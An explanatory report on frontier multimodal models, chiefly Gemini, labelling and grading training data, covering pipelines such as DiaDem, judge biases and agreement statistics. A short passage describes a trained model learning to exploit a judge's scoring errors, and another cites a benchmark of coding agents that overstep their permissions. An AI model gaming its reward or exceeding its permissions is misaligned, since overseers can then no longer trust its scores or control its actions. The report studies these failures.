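# Frontier multimodal models as annotators and judges of training data: reliability, bias and errors

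## What does it mean for a multimodal model to label or grade data?

A multimodal model is a neural network that takes in several kinds of data, usually text, images and sound, and in most cases returns text. Companies sell these models as general assistants, but developers also use them to build other AI systems. An annotator model labels raw data, such as recordings, with the transcripts, captions, speaker names or emotions that a new system needs for its training. A judge scores or compares another system's outputs. One product, such as Google's Gemini, can fill both roles in the same project, doing work that people would otherwise do.

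### How a clip becomes text

Suppose a twenty-second clip shows a woman and a man leaving a flat. She asks, "Did you lock the door?" The camera stays on her face while he answers off-screen, "I thought you did."

A language model works on tokens, small units that stand for pieces of words. A multimodal model also converts pictures and sound into tokens, so the same network can process everything in one sequence. According to Google's developer guide, Gemini by default takes one still frame from each second of video and turns it into 66 tokens, or 258 at higher resolution. It turns each second of sound into another 32 tokens and adds a timestamp every second. The 20-second clip therefore reaches the network as 20 frames and about 640 tokens of sound, about 2,000 tokens in all, or nearly 6,000 at the higher resolution. The developer's instruction ("write down who says what") comes next, and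 the network then produces its answer one token at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens.

The default setting keeps one frame per second, or one in 24 from film shot at 24 frames a second, and Google warns that it may miss details in rapid motion or quick scene changes. Frames a second apart can hardly show lips moving in time with words, so the model has to judge who answered in the hallway mostly from the voices and what was said. Developers can set a different frame rate. Several Gemini models released in 2026 also offer an "agentic" mode, in which the model selects which parts of the video, audio or transcript to load. Two labels for the same clip may therefore rest on different evidence, even when the instruction was the same.

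Gemini is also proprietary, which matters more for data work than for casual use. A customer sends requests to Google's servers through a programming interface (API) and pays by the token. Google keeps the weights, the learned numbers that determine the model's answers, so a customer cannot save a copy of the model or inspect it to find out why a label was wrong. Outsiders also cannot easily learn whether a test clip was in the training data. Stanford CRFM, a university centre, scores AI developers on disclosure, and its *Google Transparency Report* gives Google zero on whether it names the sources of user data behind its model. Google had answered with a general description of web documents, code, images, audio and video.

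The provider also decides how long a model version stays available. Some Google Cloud model names are designed to switch to the newest stable model, and even a name that looks fixed can later refer to a different one. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since 1 December 2026.

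### The four jobs

In the simplest job, the annotator model receives the hallway clip and writes a label, such as "The woman asks whether he locked the door, and the man, off screen, says he thought she had." Even this short label contains two claims, one about what was said and one about who said it (speaker attribution), and the model can get either one wrong while getting the other right.

Correcting a label is a different task, because the model starts from an existing draft. Suppose the draft has the words right but gives both lines to the woman. The model should move the second line to the man and leave the rest alone, but it may miss the mistake or spoil a line that was right. Developers sometimes use different models for writing and correcting. For *DiaDem*, a project on captioning video dialogue, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write descriptions and Gemini 3 Pro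 correct the speaker attribution, after noticing in sample cases that the older model transcribed better and the newer one matched lines to speakers better.

In grading for evaluation, the judge assesses how well another system has captioned a clip. It usually compares the caption with a reference label, which is treated as correct and which people have normally made or corrected. In the DiaDem benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash receives the video and two descriptions of a speaker, one from the caption and one from the reference, and returns a yes or no on whether they match. The verdicts go into a table of results. Wrong verdicts mislead readers about which captioning system is best, but they don't change the systems.

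Grading as a reward can use the same question and the same judge as grading for evaluation, but the mark is then used to train the system that wrote the caption. Because training favours whatever earns a high mark, the system can learn to write captions that trigger the judge's mistakes, including mistakes that would have changed its score by only half a point in an evaluation.

### Teacher and student

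The model that supplies labels or scores is the teacher, and the model trained on them is the student. Labels and scores affect the student's training in different ways.

Labels usually enter training through supervised fine-tuning. The student, a model that already has some general ability, receives the clip, and the training procedure adjusts its weights to make each token of the teacher's label more probable. The procedure cannot distinguish good labels from bad ones, so if the label attributes the man's line to the woman, each pass over that example makes the student slightly more likely to name the wrong speaker.

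In reinforcement learning, the student model writes several captions for one clip, the judge scores each, and training makes the better-scored captions more likely. DiaDem used a variant called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a caption's effect on training depends on how far its score is from the group's average. If four captions score 4, 4, 3 and 1, the average is 3, so the first two become more likely, the third is unchanged and the last becomes less likely. A judge that scores every caption one point too high would give 5, 5, 4 and 2, but the differences from the average would be the same, and so would the training. A constant gap like this between a judge's scores and human scores is a calibration offset. But if the judge adds the extra point only to the longest caption, the student learns to write long captions.

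Some developers train a model specifically to judge responses and call it a reward model. *Omni-Reward* (2025) defines the task for text, images, video, audio and 3D as predicting which of two responses to a request people prefer under a stated criterion. The criterion is needed because which response is better depends on what it is for. For example, one caption of the hallway clip may describe the coats and the light beautifully, while another gets the speakers right.

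### One at a time or side by side

A judge can work in two main ways. In pointwise judging, it scores a single output, often from 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, it compares two outputs and picks the better one, sometimes with a tie allowed. Either method can include a reference answer. Some studies also have the judge rank a whole batch.

In pairwise judging, a model can notice that one caption names the wrong speaker and the other does not, without having a stable idea of what a score of 4 means. *AudioJudge* (2025), a study of models that judge speech recordings, found pairwise results consistently more reliable than pointwise ones. However, pairwise judging can require many more judgments. Scoring twenty captioning systems individually takes twenty scores per clip, while comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons.

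In practice the figure may double, because the order of presentation can sway the verdict. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave text judges pairs of very similar answers and then swapped the order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 23.8%. The test was hard, since people might not have been able to tell some of the answers apart either, and these models are long out of date. The remedy is still useful, which is to ask the judge twice, once in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree.

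### From text to sound and video

By 2023, chatbots had become hard to test with multiple-choice questions, and Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". Their study that year compared GPT-4's judgments of open-ended chatbot answers with thousands of human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. The result did much to make model judging respectable, though the study covered only written answers.

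A year later, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to images in *MLLM-as-a-Judge*. They had eleven models judge answers to more than 4,000 questions and instructions about images, then compared the results with human annotators' judgments. The models agreed much more closely with the annotators when choosing between two answers than when scoring one or ranking several. GPT-4V performed best. The first version of Gemini mostly gave scores around 4 out of 5 and rarely gave a 1 or a 2.

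Models came to judge sound in 2025 and 2026, at first often after it had been converted to text. *Hearing Between the Lines* (2026) prints the prompts for a judge that receives recordings and for one that receives only transcripts, though both prompts introduce the judge as an evaluator of audio outputs. In the hallway clip, "I thought you did" can be an apology or an accusation, but the transcript is the same either way. By August 2026, *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (2026) could survey work in which models with audio input judge speech quality, rhythm and speaking style, alongside reward models trained to score whole spoken dialogues. Judges of video with sound, like the one in DiaDem, date from the same period.

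Google now sells judging as a separate product. In November 2026 it released Gemini Decision 1, which *Gemini Decisions API* (Choi and Yu, 2026) presents as a model for fast, calibrated decisions across media. "Calibrated" should mean that answers given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The model writes no text. According to Newzroom dot Africa's *Google launches an API that quickly scores yes/no, multiple-choice and rubric questions* (2026), it scores a fixed set of options in a single pass, for up to 1,000 questions about one input, and its intended uses include grading content.

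Labeling with a model is attractive largely because it saves money. On Google's December 2026 prices, as Releasebot records them, Gemini 4 Carbon costs $4 per million tokens of input and $20 per million of output. Sending it the hallway clip at higher resolution costs about 2.4 cents. If the answer, including the hidden reasoning that Google bills as output, runs to 1,000 tokens, it adds 2 cents. Labeling 70,000 such clips, as many as the dialogue captions that DiaDem's builders produced for fine-tuning, would therefore cost about $3,100. Google charges half price for requests that can wait about a day, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A person would need almost 390 hours just to play the clips once. The saving shrinks as people have to check more of the model's labels.

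### How labels and grades fail

Whether checking is worth the money depends on the kind of error, since a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another.

Random error varies from one request to the next. Because the network picks its tokens partly by chance, it may transcribe the woman's question as "lock the door" on one request and "block the door" on another. Repeating the request and taking the majority answer helps. If a transcript gets a given word wrong one time in ten, and the mistakes are independent, the majority of three transcripts gets it wrong less than three times in a hundred. Developers have also reduced the variation by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the network pick the likeliest tokens more often, but Google deprecated that setting in July 2026, when it released Gemini 3.6 Flash.

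Repeating a judgment does not remove systematic error. An annotator model that attributes speech to whichever face is on screen will assign the man's answer to the woman three times out of three, and the unanimous vote makes the wrong label look more reliable. Judge models also make systematic errors. Gemini's early tendency to give 4 out of 5 was worse than a calibration offset, because bunched scores also hide real differences between answers. Judges can also rely on shortcuts, which are easily detected cues that affect a judgment but are not evidence of quality. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers by rewording their lists without adding new information. The padding misled Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 in 91.3% of cases and GPT-4 in 8.7%.

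Bias toward a source means that a judge's score depends partly on whose output it is grading. The best-known form is self-preference, a judge's tendency to score its own output higher than the quality warrants. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. Zheng and colleagues reasonably declined to call this proof, because the data were limited, GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing its quality.

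Version shift occurs when labels or scores change because a different model now produces them. Even if the new model grades consistently, its scores may not be comparable with the old model's. Zheng and colleagues expected a change of judge to affect pointwise scores more than pairwise verdicts. Such a change can happen within months. The DiaDem benchmark, published in January 2026, relied on three Gemini models. Google shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March and redirected its name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Since 1 December, it has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite. Anyone who now reran the benchmark through Google's API under the old names would get scores from a different judge, and could not tell from the scores alone whether the captions had improved.

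## How does a real labelling pipeline use these models?

DiaDem, the dialogue-captioning project from January 2026, is worth following closely because its team published their prompts along with their results. The goal was a small, 7-billion-parameter model whose captions correctly report who said what. The team started with the captioning model from *AVoCaDO* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which much the same team had trained to describe picture and sound together. They then used Gemini to write most of the new training data.

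### From clip to training caption

Chen and colleagues gathered 70,000 clips with dialogue from films, YouTube, TikTok and similar sources. For each clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro transcribes every line in the language spoken and briefly describes the speaker, for example as "man in red shirt".

Gemini 3 Pro then checks this draft against the clip, but its prompt covers only the speakers. If the draft for the hallway clip has the woman asking about "blocking" the door, or leaves out the man's answer, the prompt contains no instruction to correct the error.

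Meanwhile AVoCaDO describes the whole clip, including the setting, the movements and the tone of voice. Gemini 3 Pro then merges this caption with the dialogue. The merging prompt lists both texts but no video, presents the dialogue as the more accurate of the two, and forbids changes to the rest of the caption. If AVoCaDO wrongly describes a voice as angry, the error therefore stays in the merged caption. Supervised fine-tuning trains DiaDem on these 70,000 captions and another 15,000 for clips without dialogue. The paper describes no human check of the 70,000.

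In the next stage, people labeled the dialogue in 3,000 more clips to provide references for reinforcement learning. DiaDem writes eight captions for each clip. Each caption's reward is the sum of a dialogue score and two scores that the team reused from AVoCaDO, one for completeness and one for length.

The team also used the dialogue score to choose which of the 3,000 clips to train on and which to repeat. Before training, they had the student model caption every clip eight times and dropped the clips on which its scores were already high and varied little, which left 2,100. After a first round of training, they picked out about 400 clips with an average score below 0.3 and used each one twice. A clip can score that low because the student captions it badly, but also because the human label is wrong or the scoring software misreads the captions. In the last two cases, a faulty example gets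 double weight.

### How the dialogue score works

Suppose the man in the hallway adds a third line. In the reference label, the woman says "Did you lock the door?" and the man says two separate lines, "I thought you did" and "Wait here." The caption under test has two lines, "Did you block the door?" and "I thought you did. Wait here.", and attributes both to the woman.

Captions are running prose, so Gemini 2.5 Pro first extracts a list of lines and speakers from the caption. Ordinary code then removes punctuation and spaces, converts the text to lowercase, and compares lines by edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity between 0 and 1. For example, "didyoulockthedoor" (17 letters) and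 "didyoublockthedoor" (18 letters) differ by one insertion, so their similarity is 1 − 1/18, or 0.944.

The man's first line matches 14 of the 22 letters in the caption's second line, a similarity of 0.636, and his second line matches the other 8, a similarity of 0.364. Joined, his two lines match the caption line exactly and score 1. The program therefore has to determine which lines to join and which to pair. It can join up to six adjacent lines on either side if they all belong to the same speaker, and it looks for pairs with a similarity of at least 0.6.

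It finds the best pairing by dynamic programming, which solves a large problem by filling in a table of solutions to smaller ones. Each cell below holds the highest total similarity possible from pairing the caption lines and reference lines up to that point.

| | No reference lines | Line 1 | Lines 1–2 | Lines 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No caption lines | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caption line 1 | 0 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
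| Caption lines 1–2 | 0 | 0.944 | 1.581 | 1.944 |

The program fills each cell with the highest value from three options. It can skip the latest caption line and copy the value above, skip the latest reference line and copy the value to the left, or pair the latest line or joined lines on each side and add their similarity to the value in the cell before those lines. In the bottom right cell, pairing the caption's second line with both of the man's lines adds 1 to the 0.944 from the first pair.

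The total still needs adjusting for length, or captions with more dialogue would score higher. Precision is the total divided by the caption's units, and recall is the total divided by the reference's units. F1 combines them as twice the total divided by the number of units on both sides. After joining, the caption and the reference have two units each, so F1 is 3.889/4 = 0.972. Chen and colleagues call this the ASR score, after automatic speech recognition. Unmatched lines increase the number of units but not the total, so omissions and inventions both lower the score.

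For the speaker score, REF, Gemini 2.5 Flash judges whether the speakers in each matched pair are the same. The first pair is a woman and a woman, so the right answer is yes. The second is a woman and a man, so it is no. One match out of two gives an F1 of 0.5. The dialogue reward is the average of the two scores, 0.736. If Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly answered yes to the second pair, a caption with the wrong speaker would get a nearly perfect reward of 0.986.

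Joining lines fixed a fault in AVoCaDO's scoring, which had matched lines strictly one to one. That scoring would have given this caption 0.516, mostly because the caption ran two sentences together. How to divide one person's speech into lines is largely a matter of taste, as Chen and colleagues point out, so a model should not lose marks for it. But joining can slightly understate mistakes. This caption gives two of the three lines to the wrong person, and after joining, the score counts that as one mistake in two.

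Edit distance also measures spelling and ignores meaning. A caption that has the man say "I thought you didn't" reverses his meaning but still scores 0.875 for the line. The speaker check is limited too. It tests only whether two phrases refer to the same person or thing in the video, and its prompt contains no dialogue. If a caption attributes a line to "a man" when two men are in the room, Gemini 2.5 Flash could reasonably accept "a man" as a match for the one who spoke.

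### One family in every role

Gemini models thus write DiaDem's training dialogue, correct it, merge it into captions, extract it again from the student's captions and grade the speakers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also drafted the dialogue for the benchmark's 1,039 clips, and people then corrected the drafts. Three of the systems that the benchmark ranks are Gemini models.

Chen and colleagues found frequent mistakes in the drafts, in both words and speakers, and had human annotators correct them. They accepted a label only when three annotators agreed and a senior supervisor had verified it, and they paid by the hour so that nobody gained by rushing. Three of the paper's authors averaged 97.9 for speakers and 97.1 for words against the finished references, so there cannot be many errors left that a careful viewer would notice. However, the annotators worked from the same draft, so they could agree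 more easily than if each had transcribed the clip from scratch.

The 70,000 training captions had no such protection. The paper shows a hospital scene in which a man speaks first, in Mandarin, and both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro leave out his line. The human reference includes it, so the omission counts against them. If this had been a training clip, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have left the line out of the draft, Gemini 3 Pro would have had no instruction to restore it, and DiaDem would have learned from the incomplete caption. A misheard word that makes sense in context could also end up in the training captions this way. So could an off-screen speaker's answer attributed to the person on screen, if both models make that mistake.

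For an error to pass the benchmark too, the annotators have to miss it. They seem most likely to miss a murmured line that is missing from a fluent draft. If they had overlooked "Wait here" in the hallway clip, a caption that also left it out would get full marks for transcription, while one that reported all three lines correctly would get 0.8, because "Wait here" would count as an invention.

This can happen without self-preference, because even a perfectly fair judge passes a mistake that it would have made itself. Chen and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge mattered by replacing both Gemini models in the scoring with Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model from Alibaba. DiaDem stayed first among eleven systems on speaker attribution, and three pairs of neighbouring systems swapped ranks. In one of those pairs, Gemini 3 Pro moved ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is good evidence that the broad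 ranking does not depend on using Gemini as the judge. The test cannot reveal errors in the references or the training captions, because it left both unchanged.

### Three other pipelines

DiaDem relies on people more than some comparable projects do. AVoCaDO is one useful comparison. Two others are *UGC-VideoCaptioner* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 3-billion-parameter model on TikTok videos, and *Omni-Captioner* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to write very detailed captions of sound and video.

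| Pipeline | Who writes the training captions | Who checks them | Judge in reinforcement learning | What people check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGC-VideoCaptioner | Gemini 2.5 Flash (20,000) | No check described | Gemini 2.5 Flash, against its own captions | 1,000 benchmark videos |
| AVoCaDO | Gemini 2.5 Pro (107,000) | GPT-4.1, for completeness | GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, against Gemini's captions | No training captions |
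| Omni-Captioner | An agent that questions Gemini, GPT-4o and Qwen models (about 70,000) | The same agent, by comparing answers | None | The benchmark |
| DiaDem | Gemini 2.5 Pro and AVoCaDO (70,000 with dialogue) | Gemini 3 Pro, for speakers | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash for dialogue, against human labels | 3,000 training clips and 1,039 benchmark clips |

UGC-VideoCaptioner has the tightest loop. Gemini 2.5 Flash writes the captions that the student learns to imitate, then scores the student's new captions from 1 to 5 against them. A caption whose invented content clearly contradicts the reference can score no more than 2. This rule is sensible if the reference is right, but if Gemini has wrongly written that the woman answers her own question, a student caption that correctly attributes the answer to the man may be penalised as invention. A second reward gives full marks for length only to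 captions longer than 70% of Gemini's, which encourages the student to copy Gemini's wordiness as well.

The paper's introduction calls the 2,000 captions used in its shorter training recipe "human-aligned", but the method section describes only captions by Gemini. The human effort went into the benchmark, where two experts reviewed every batch of 50 videos and sent back any batch with more than 3% errors. The work, including selecting videos and preparing questions, took over 350 hours for 1,000 videos, or about 21 minutes for each video of under a minute. At that pace, and at the $10 an hour that DiaDem's annotators earned, 20,000 training videos would take 7,000 hours and cost $70,000, which helps explain why developers save their annotators for the test set.

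AVoCaDO uses one company's model to write captions and another's to check them. AVoCaDO found that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes dropped details when it described picture and sound together. Gemini therefore captions the frames and the soundtrack separately, then combines the two captions while watching the video again. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compares the captions from before and after the merge and rates from 1 to 5 how completely the merged caption keeps the details. AVoCaDO discards captions rated below 4.

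This catches omissions in the merge, which the team was worried about, but not falsehoods, because GPT-4.1 receives only the captions. If Gemini's description of the soundtrack contains a line that nobody spoke, a merged caption that correctly drops the line looks less complete than one that keeps it. The same captions then serve as references for reinforcement learning, where GPT-4.1 checks whether the student model mentions their main points. DiaDem's 3,000 human labels were a real improvement on this, but its descriptions of everything other than dialogue come from AVoCaDO, so they still reflect some of what that earlier model learned from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

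Omni-Captioner goes furthest in having models check one another. Ma and colleagues started from the finding that longer captions from Gemini 2.5 Pro contain more correct details but also more false ones. In response, they use a language model that cannot see or hear the clip. On each of up to ten turns, it selects a tool and sends it one question, such as what language someone is speaking. It then writes the caption from the answers. The tools include Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, two versions of GPT-4o that handle sound, and Qwen2.5-Omni.

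The detective's prompt says that these observers may be wrong and should be checked against one another. But the observers' own prompt says, "There is no room for error, uncertainty, or personal bias." An observer that is unsure of a spoken word is therefore instructed to answer as if it were certain, so the detective loses the best clue about which answers to doubt.

In tests by Ma and colleagues, more turns of cross-checking produced more correct details and reduced false ones. The rate of false details stopped falling after about five or six turns, while correct details kept accumulating. Ma and colleagues conclude that the tools make some errors that further questioning rarely corrects. Among these projects, this is the best evidence on how far models from different companies can replace human checking. They remove some errors, and those that remain are probably ones on which the tools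 agree or which none of them can resolve. People corrected the descriptions behind the benchmark by hand, but not the training captions.

### What the providers' terms allow

All four projects train a model on the output of someone else's commercial model, and providers restrict this by contract. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026), in force since 23 March, forbid customers to use the services "to develop models that compete with the Services" or to try to extract or replicate the underlying models. Google does not claim ownership of what Gemini generates, so a customer can own a caption and still be barred from using it to develop a competing model. The terms ban all training on answers that draw on Google Search. They have changed little recently. According to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), an edit in September only replaced the name of one Gemini model with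 another.

OpenAI's May 2025 Services Agreement has a similar restriction. The customer owns the output but may not use it to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products, "except for a Permitted Exception". OpenAI's older *Business Terms* spelled out two exceptions. Customers could fine-tune OpenAI's own models, and they could build models that mainly classify or organize data, provided they did not distribute or sell those models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, still refer business customers to the Services Agreement.

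Anthropic's Commercial Terms, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, bar customers from using its services to build a competing product, "including to train competing AI models", unless Anthropic expressly approves. ConductAtlas dates these terms to June 2025 and notes that customers own their outputs under these terms too. Anthropic's consumer terms include a similar ban.

The clauses don't specify how similar two models must be to count as competing. A private classifier that sorts clips by number of speakers would have fitted OpenAI's older exception. A captioning model offered to the public is harder to defend, since customers pay to use Gemini for captioning video. Using the provider's model only as a judge does not clearly help, because Google's clause covers any use of its services to develop a competing model, and a reward score affects what the student model learns even if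 the training data contains no text written by Gemini.

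## How is agreement with people measured, and when does a high figure mislead?

To check how well a model labels or grades, developers usually have people do part of the same work, then report how often the model and the people agree. Agreement is often above 80%. Whether that is good depends on what agreement a careless judge would have reached on the same sample, and on how often people agree with one another.

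### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It can be high even when the raters pay no attention to the items. If each rater labels a random 95% of clips normal and the rest gibberish, they will agree on 90.5% of clips on average (0.95² + 0.05²).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if both raters assigned labels at random while keeping their overall share of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

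*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) tested speech models that listen and talk at the same time, and found that they can fall into repetition, silence or gibberish in long conversations. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the transcript of each minute and labeled it as gibberish or not. To check those labels, eight people listened to 40 one-minute clips, 20 that Gemini had flagged and 20 that it had not. A clip counted as gibberish if at least five listeners said so.

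| | People: gibberish | People: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini: gibberish | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Gemini: normal | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Gemini and the listeners agree on 36 of 40 clips, so Pₒ is 0.90. By chance, both would label 20/40 × 24/40 = 0.30 of the clips "gibberish" and 20/40 × 16/40 = 0.20 "normal", so Pₑ is 0.50. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.80. With so few clips, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.61 to 0.99.

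The table leaves the false-alarm rate especially uncertain. Gemini flagged none of the 16 clips that people heard as normal, but a judge that wrongly flags 5% of normal clips would have a 44% chance of doing the same, and one that wrongly flags 17% would have about a 5% chance. This uncertainty hardly matters when half the clips are gibberish. Suppose instead that only 5% are gibberish, and that Gemini examines 1,000 clips and finds five-sixths of the gibberish ones, as it did here.

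| False-alarm rate | Gibberish clips flagged | Normal clips flagged | Flags that are right | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 42 | 0 | 100% | 0.90 |
| 5% | 42 | 48 | 47% | 0.57 |
| 17% | 42 | 162 | 21% | 0.27 |

The 16 clips cannot rule out any of these rows. The five-sixths figure is also doubtful, because it depends on the even split between flagged and unflagged clips. If Gemini flagged only 5% of a collection, and a fifth of the rest were gibberish (4 of 20, as here), it would have found about 21% of the gibberish. Kim and colleagues warn that the 90% agreement may not hold on their full benchmark.

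The main results are more reassuring about false alarms than the listening study is. After the researchers changed how two of the speech models manage memory, Gemini flagged no minutes in 80 replayed conversations of about an hour each, so its false-alarm rate on those models' normal speech must be far below 5%. A developer who used the same judge on other recordings would have only the 40 clips as evidence.

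### When one label dominates

Kappa can also be very low when raters agree on most items. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) studied the extraction of legal reasoning from court decisions and had two annotators rate the form of summaries of 28 legal issues. They gave the same score to 22 summaries (78.6%) and were never more than one point apart, yet kappa was −0.11. These figures would result if one annotator gave a 4 to two summaries, the other gave a 4 to four different summaries, and all their other scores were 5. The agreement expected by chance would then be 80.6%, slightly higher than the observed 78.6%.

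Statisticians call this the prevalence paradox, and researchers often treat the low kappa as an artefact. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, compared Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts with people's. Kappa was 0.85 for violations that involved reading files but just below zero for two other measures. The paper attributes most such scores to the rarity of the violations, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. But in the reconstructed legal example, where kappa was −0.11, the annotators also never picked out the same flawed summary, which matters to anyone who wants a judge to find flawed summaries.

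Some alternatives to kappa give much higher figures when one label dominates. For two labels, the prevalence-adjusted kappa (PABAK) in *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reduces to 2Pₒ − 1, where Pₒ is raw agreement. Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of "yes" labels. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question 11.8% of the time. For these answers, kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, and the AC1 figure implies raw agreement of about 88%.

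Percent agreement, PABAK and AC1 can be misleadingly high when one label is rare. Suppose 5% of clips are gibberish and a judge never flags any. Its percent agreement is 95%, its PABAK is 0.90 and its AC1 is 0.95, but its kappa is 0. Only the kappa would stop a developer from using this judge. Reporting raw agreement beside the chance-corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does, helps readers recognise a lopsided sample, but a developer who cares about the rare cases still has to collect more of them.

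### Agreement on scores

Scores from 1 to 5 allow near misses, and researchers often report the share of items on which judge and people are within one point. They also report correlations. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x and y are the two raters' scores for an item, and x̄ and ȳ are the raters' average scores across all items. Spearman's ρ, a rank correlation, uses the same calculation but replaces each score with its rank among that rater's scores. Both run from −1 to 1.

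A judge can do well on correlation and badly on closeness, or the reverse. Suppose people score three captions 5, 4 and 3. A judge that scores them 3, 2 and 1 has a perfect correlation but is never within one point, because its scores are all two points lower. A judge that gives every caption a 4 is always within one point, but its scores don't show which caption is better.

Krippendorff's alpha extends chance correction to scores and to any number of raters:

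α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between ratings of the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the items. Researchers choose how much weight to give a one-point disagreement relative to a three-point one. Alpha penalises offsets between raters as well as differences in how they rank items, and like kappa it falls towards zero when nearly all the ratings are the same.

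In 2023, GPT-4 matched the level of agreement between people on the MT-Bench benchmark. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reanalysed human votes from that benchmark and found 82.7% agreement between people but an alpha of only 0.478. Matching people on MT-Bench is therefore a more modest achievement than the percentage suggests.

### Gemini as a fourth rater

*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest test of a Gemini model as a judge of raw conversation audio. It comes from Salesforce, which runs voice agents for customer support. The team collected 209 recordings, 152 of ordinary conversations and 57 with deliberately damaged sound. Three trained raters scored each recording from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, giving 5,016 ratings in total. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same dimensions from the same stereo audio, without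 a transcript. The team concluded that Gemini can replace a human rater, or be added as a fourth rater, on the dimensions where the evidence supports it.

The table below gives their main results and adds a column showing how often a judge that always answered "5" would have been within one point of the average human score. The added figures come from their counts of recordings whose average human score was 4 or more.

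| Dimension | Average human score | Gemini within one point | Always "5" within one point | Gemini–human ρ | Human–human ρ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 4.88 | 92.3% | 97.1% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Speech clarity | 4.43 | 90.9% | 88.5% | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.15 |
| Audio clarity | 4.33 | 89.0% | 87.1% | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Natural rhythm and intonation | 3.94 | 67.5% | 59.8% | 0.08 | 0.11 | −0.05 |
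| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 4.71 | 66.5% | 91.4% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Sound during interruptions | 3.20 | 60.3% | 26.8% | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Adapting speaking rate | 4.03 | 48.8% | 66.5% | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Overall fidelity | 4.38 | 43.5% | 84.2% | −0.01 | 0.11 | −0.01 |

The constant judge beats Gemini on four of the eight dimensions, including the one with the 92.3% figure. It averages 75% across all eight, compared with Gemini's 70%. A judge that always answered "4" would do at least as well as that. Gemini is clearly better only on the sound of interruptions, where people used more of the scale, and somewhat better on rhythm and intonation. The comparison on overall fidelity is partly unfair to Gemini, because the production prompt let it choose among only three levels, which the team converted to 1, 3 and 5.

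Sayyad and colleagues attribute the near-zero alphas to high scores with little variation. They say the human panel agrees about most recordings, but alpha does not reflect this when scores vary so little. This explanation fits accent handling, where all three raters were within a point of one another on 88.5% of recordings. It does not fit speech clarity or the sound of interruptions, where averaging the raters' scores hid their disagreement. The 90.9% figure for speech clarity is the share of recordings on which Gemini was close to the raters' average. The three raters were within a point of one another on only 50.7% of recordings, and one gave an average of 3.74 while another gave 4.85. For the sound of interruptions, the raters were within a point of one another on just 17.7%.

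The case for treating Gemini as a fourth rater rests mainly on rank correlation. On five of the eight dimensions, Gemini's correlation with people was within 0.07 of people's correlation with one another. The team chose that threshold after looking at the data, which the paper discloses. On those five dimensions, the human correlations ran from 0.01 to 0.17, so there was almost no agreement for Gemini to match. A judge scoring at random would have an expected correlation of zero, which is within 0.12 of the human figure on five of the eight dimensions, compared with six for Gemini.

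People agree even less about ordinary conversations. Without the damaged recordings, the human correlation on audio clarity falls from 0.47 to 0.07. The highest human correlation on any dimension is 0.27, for the sound of interruptions, where Gemini reaches 0.12. The paper calls Gemini a defensible fourth rater for this kind of traffic, in which nearly every call sounds fine. But if three people cannot agree on which calls sound better, their scores cannot show that a fourth rater judges them well. The study does show that Gemini is no more of an outlier than a person would be on several dimensions, but this is weak support for adding it as a rater when the people barely agree with each other.

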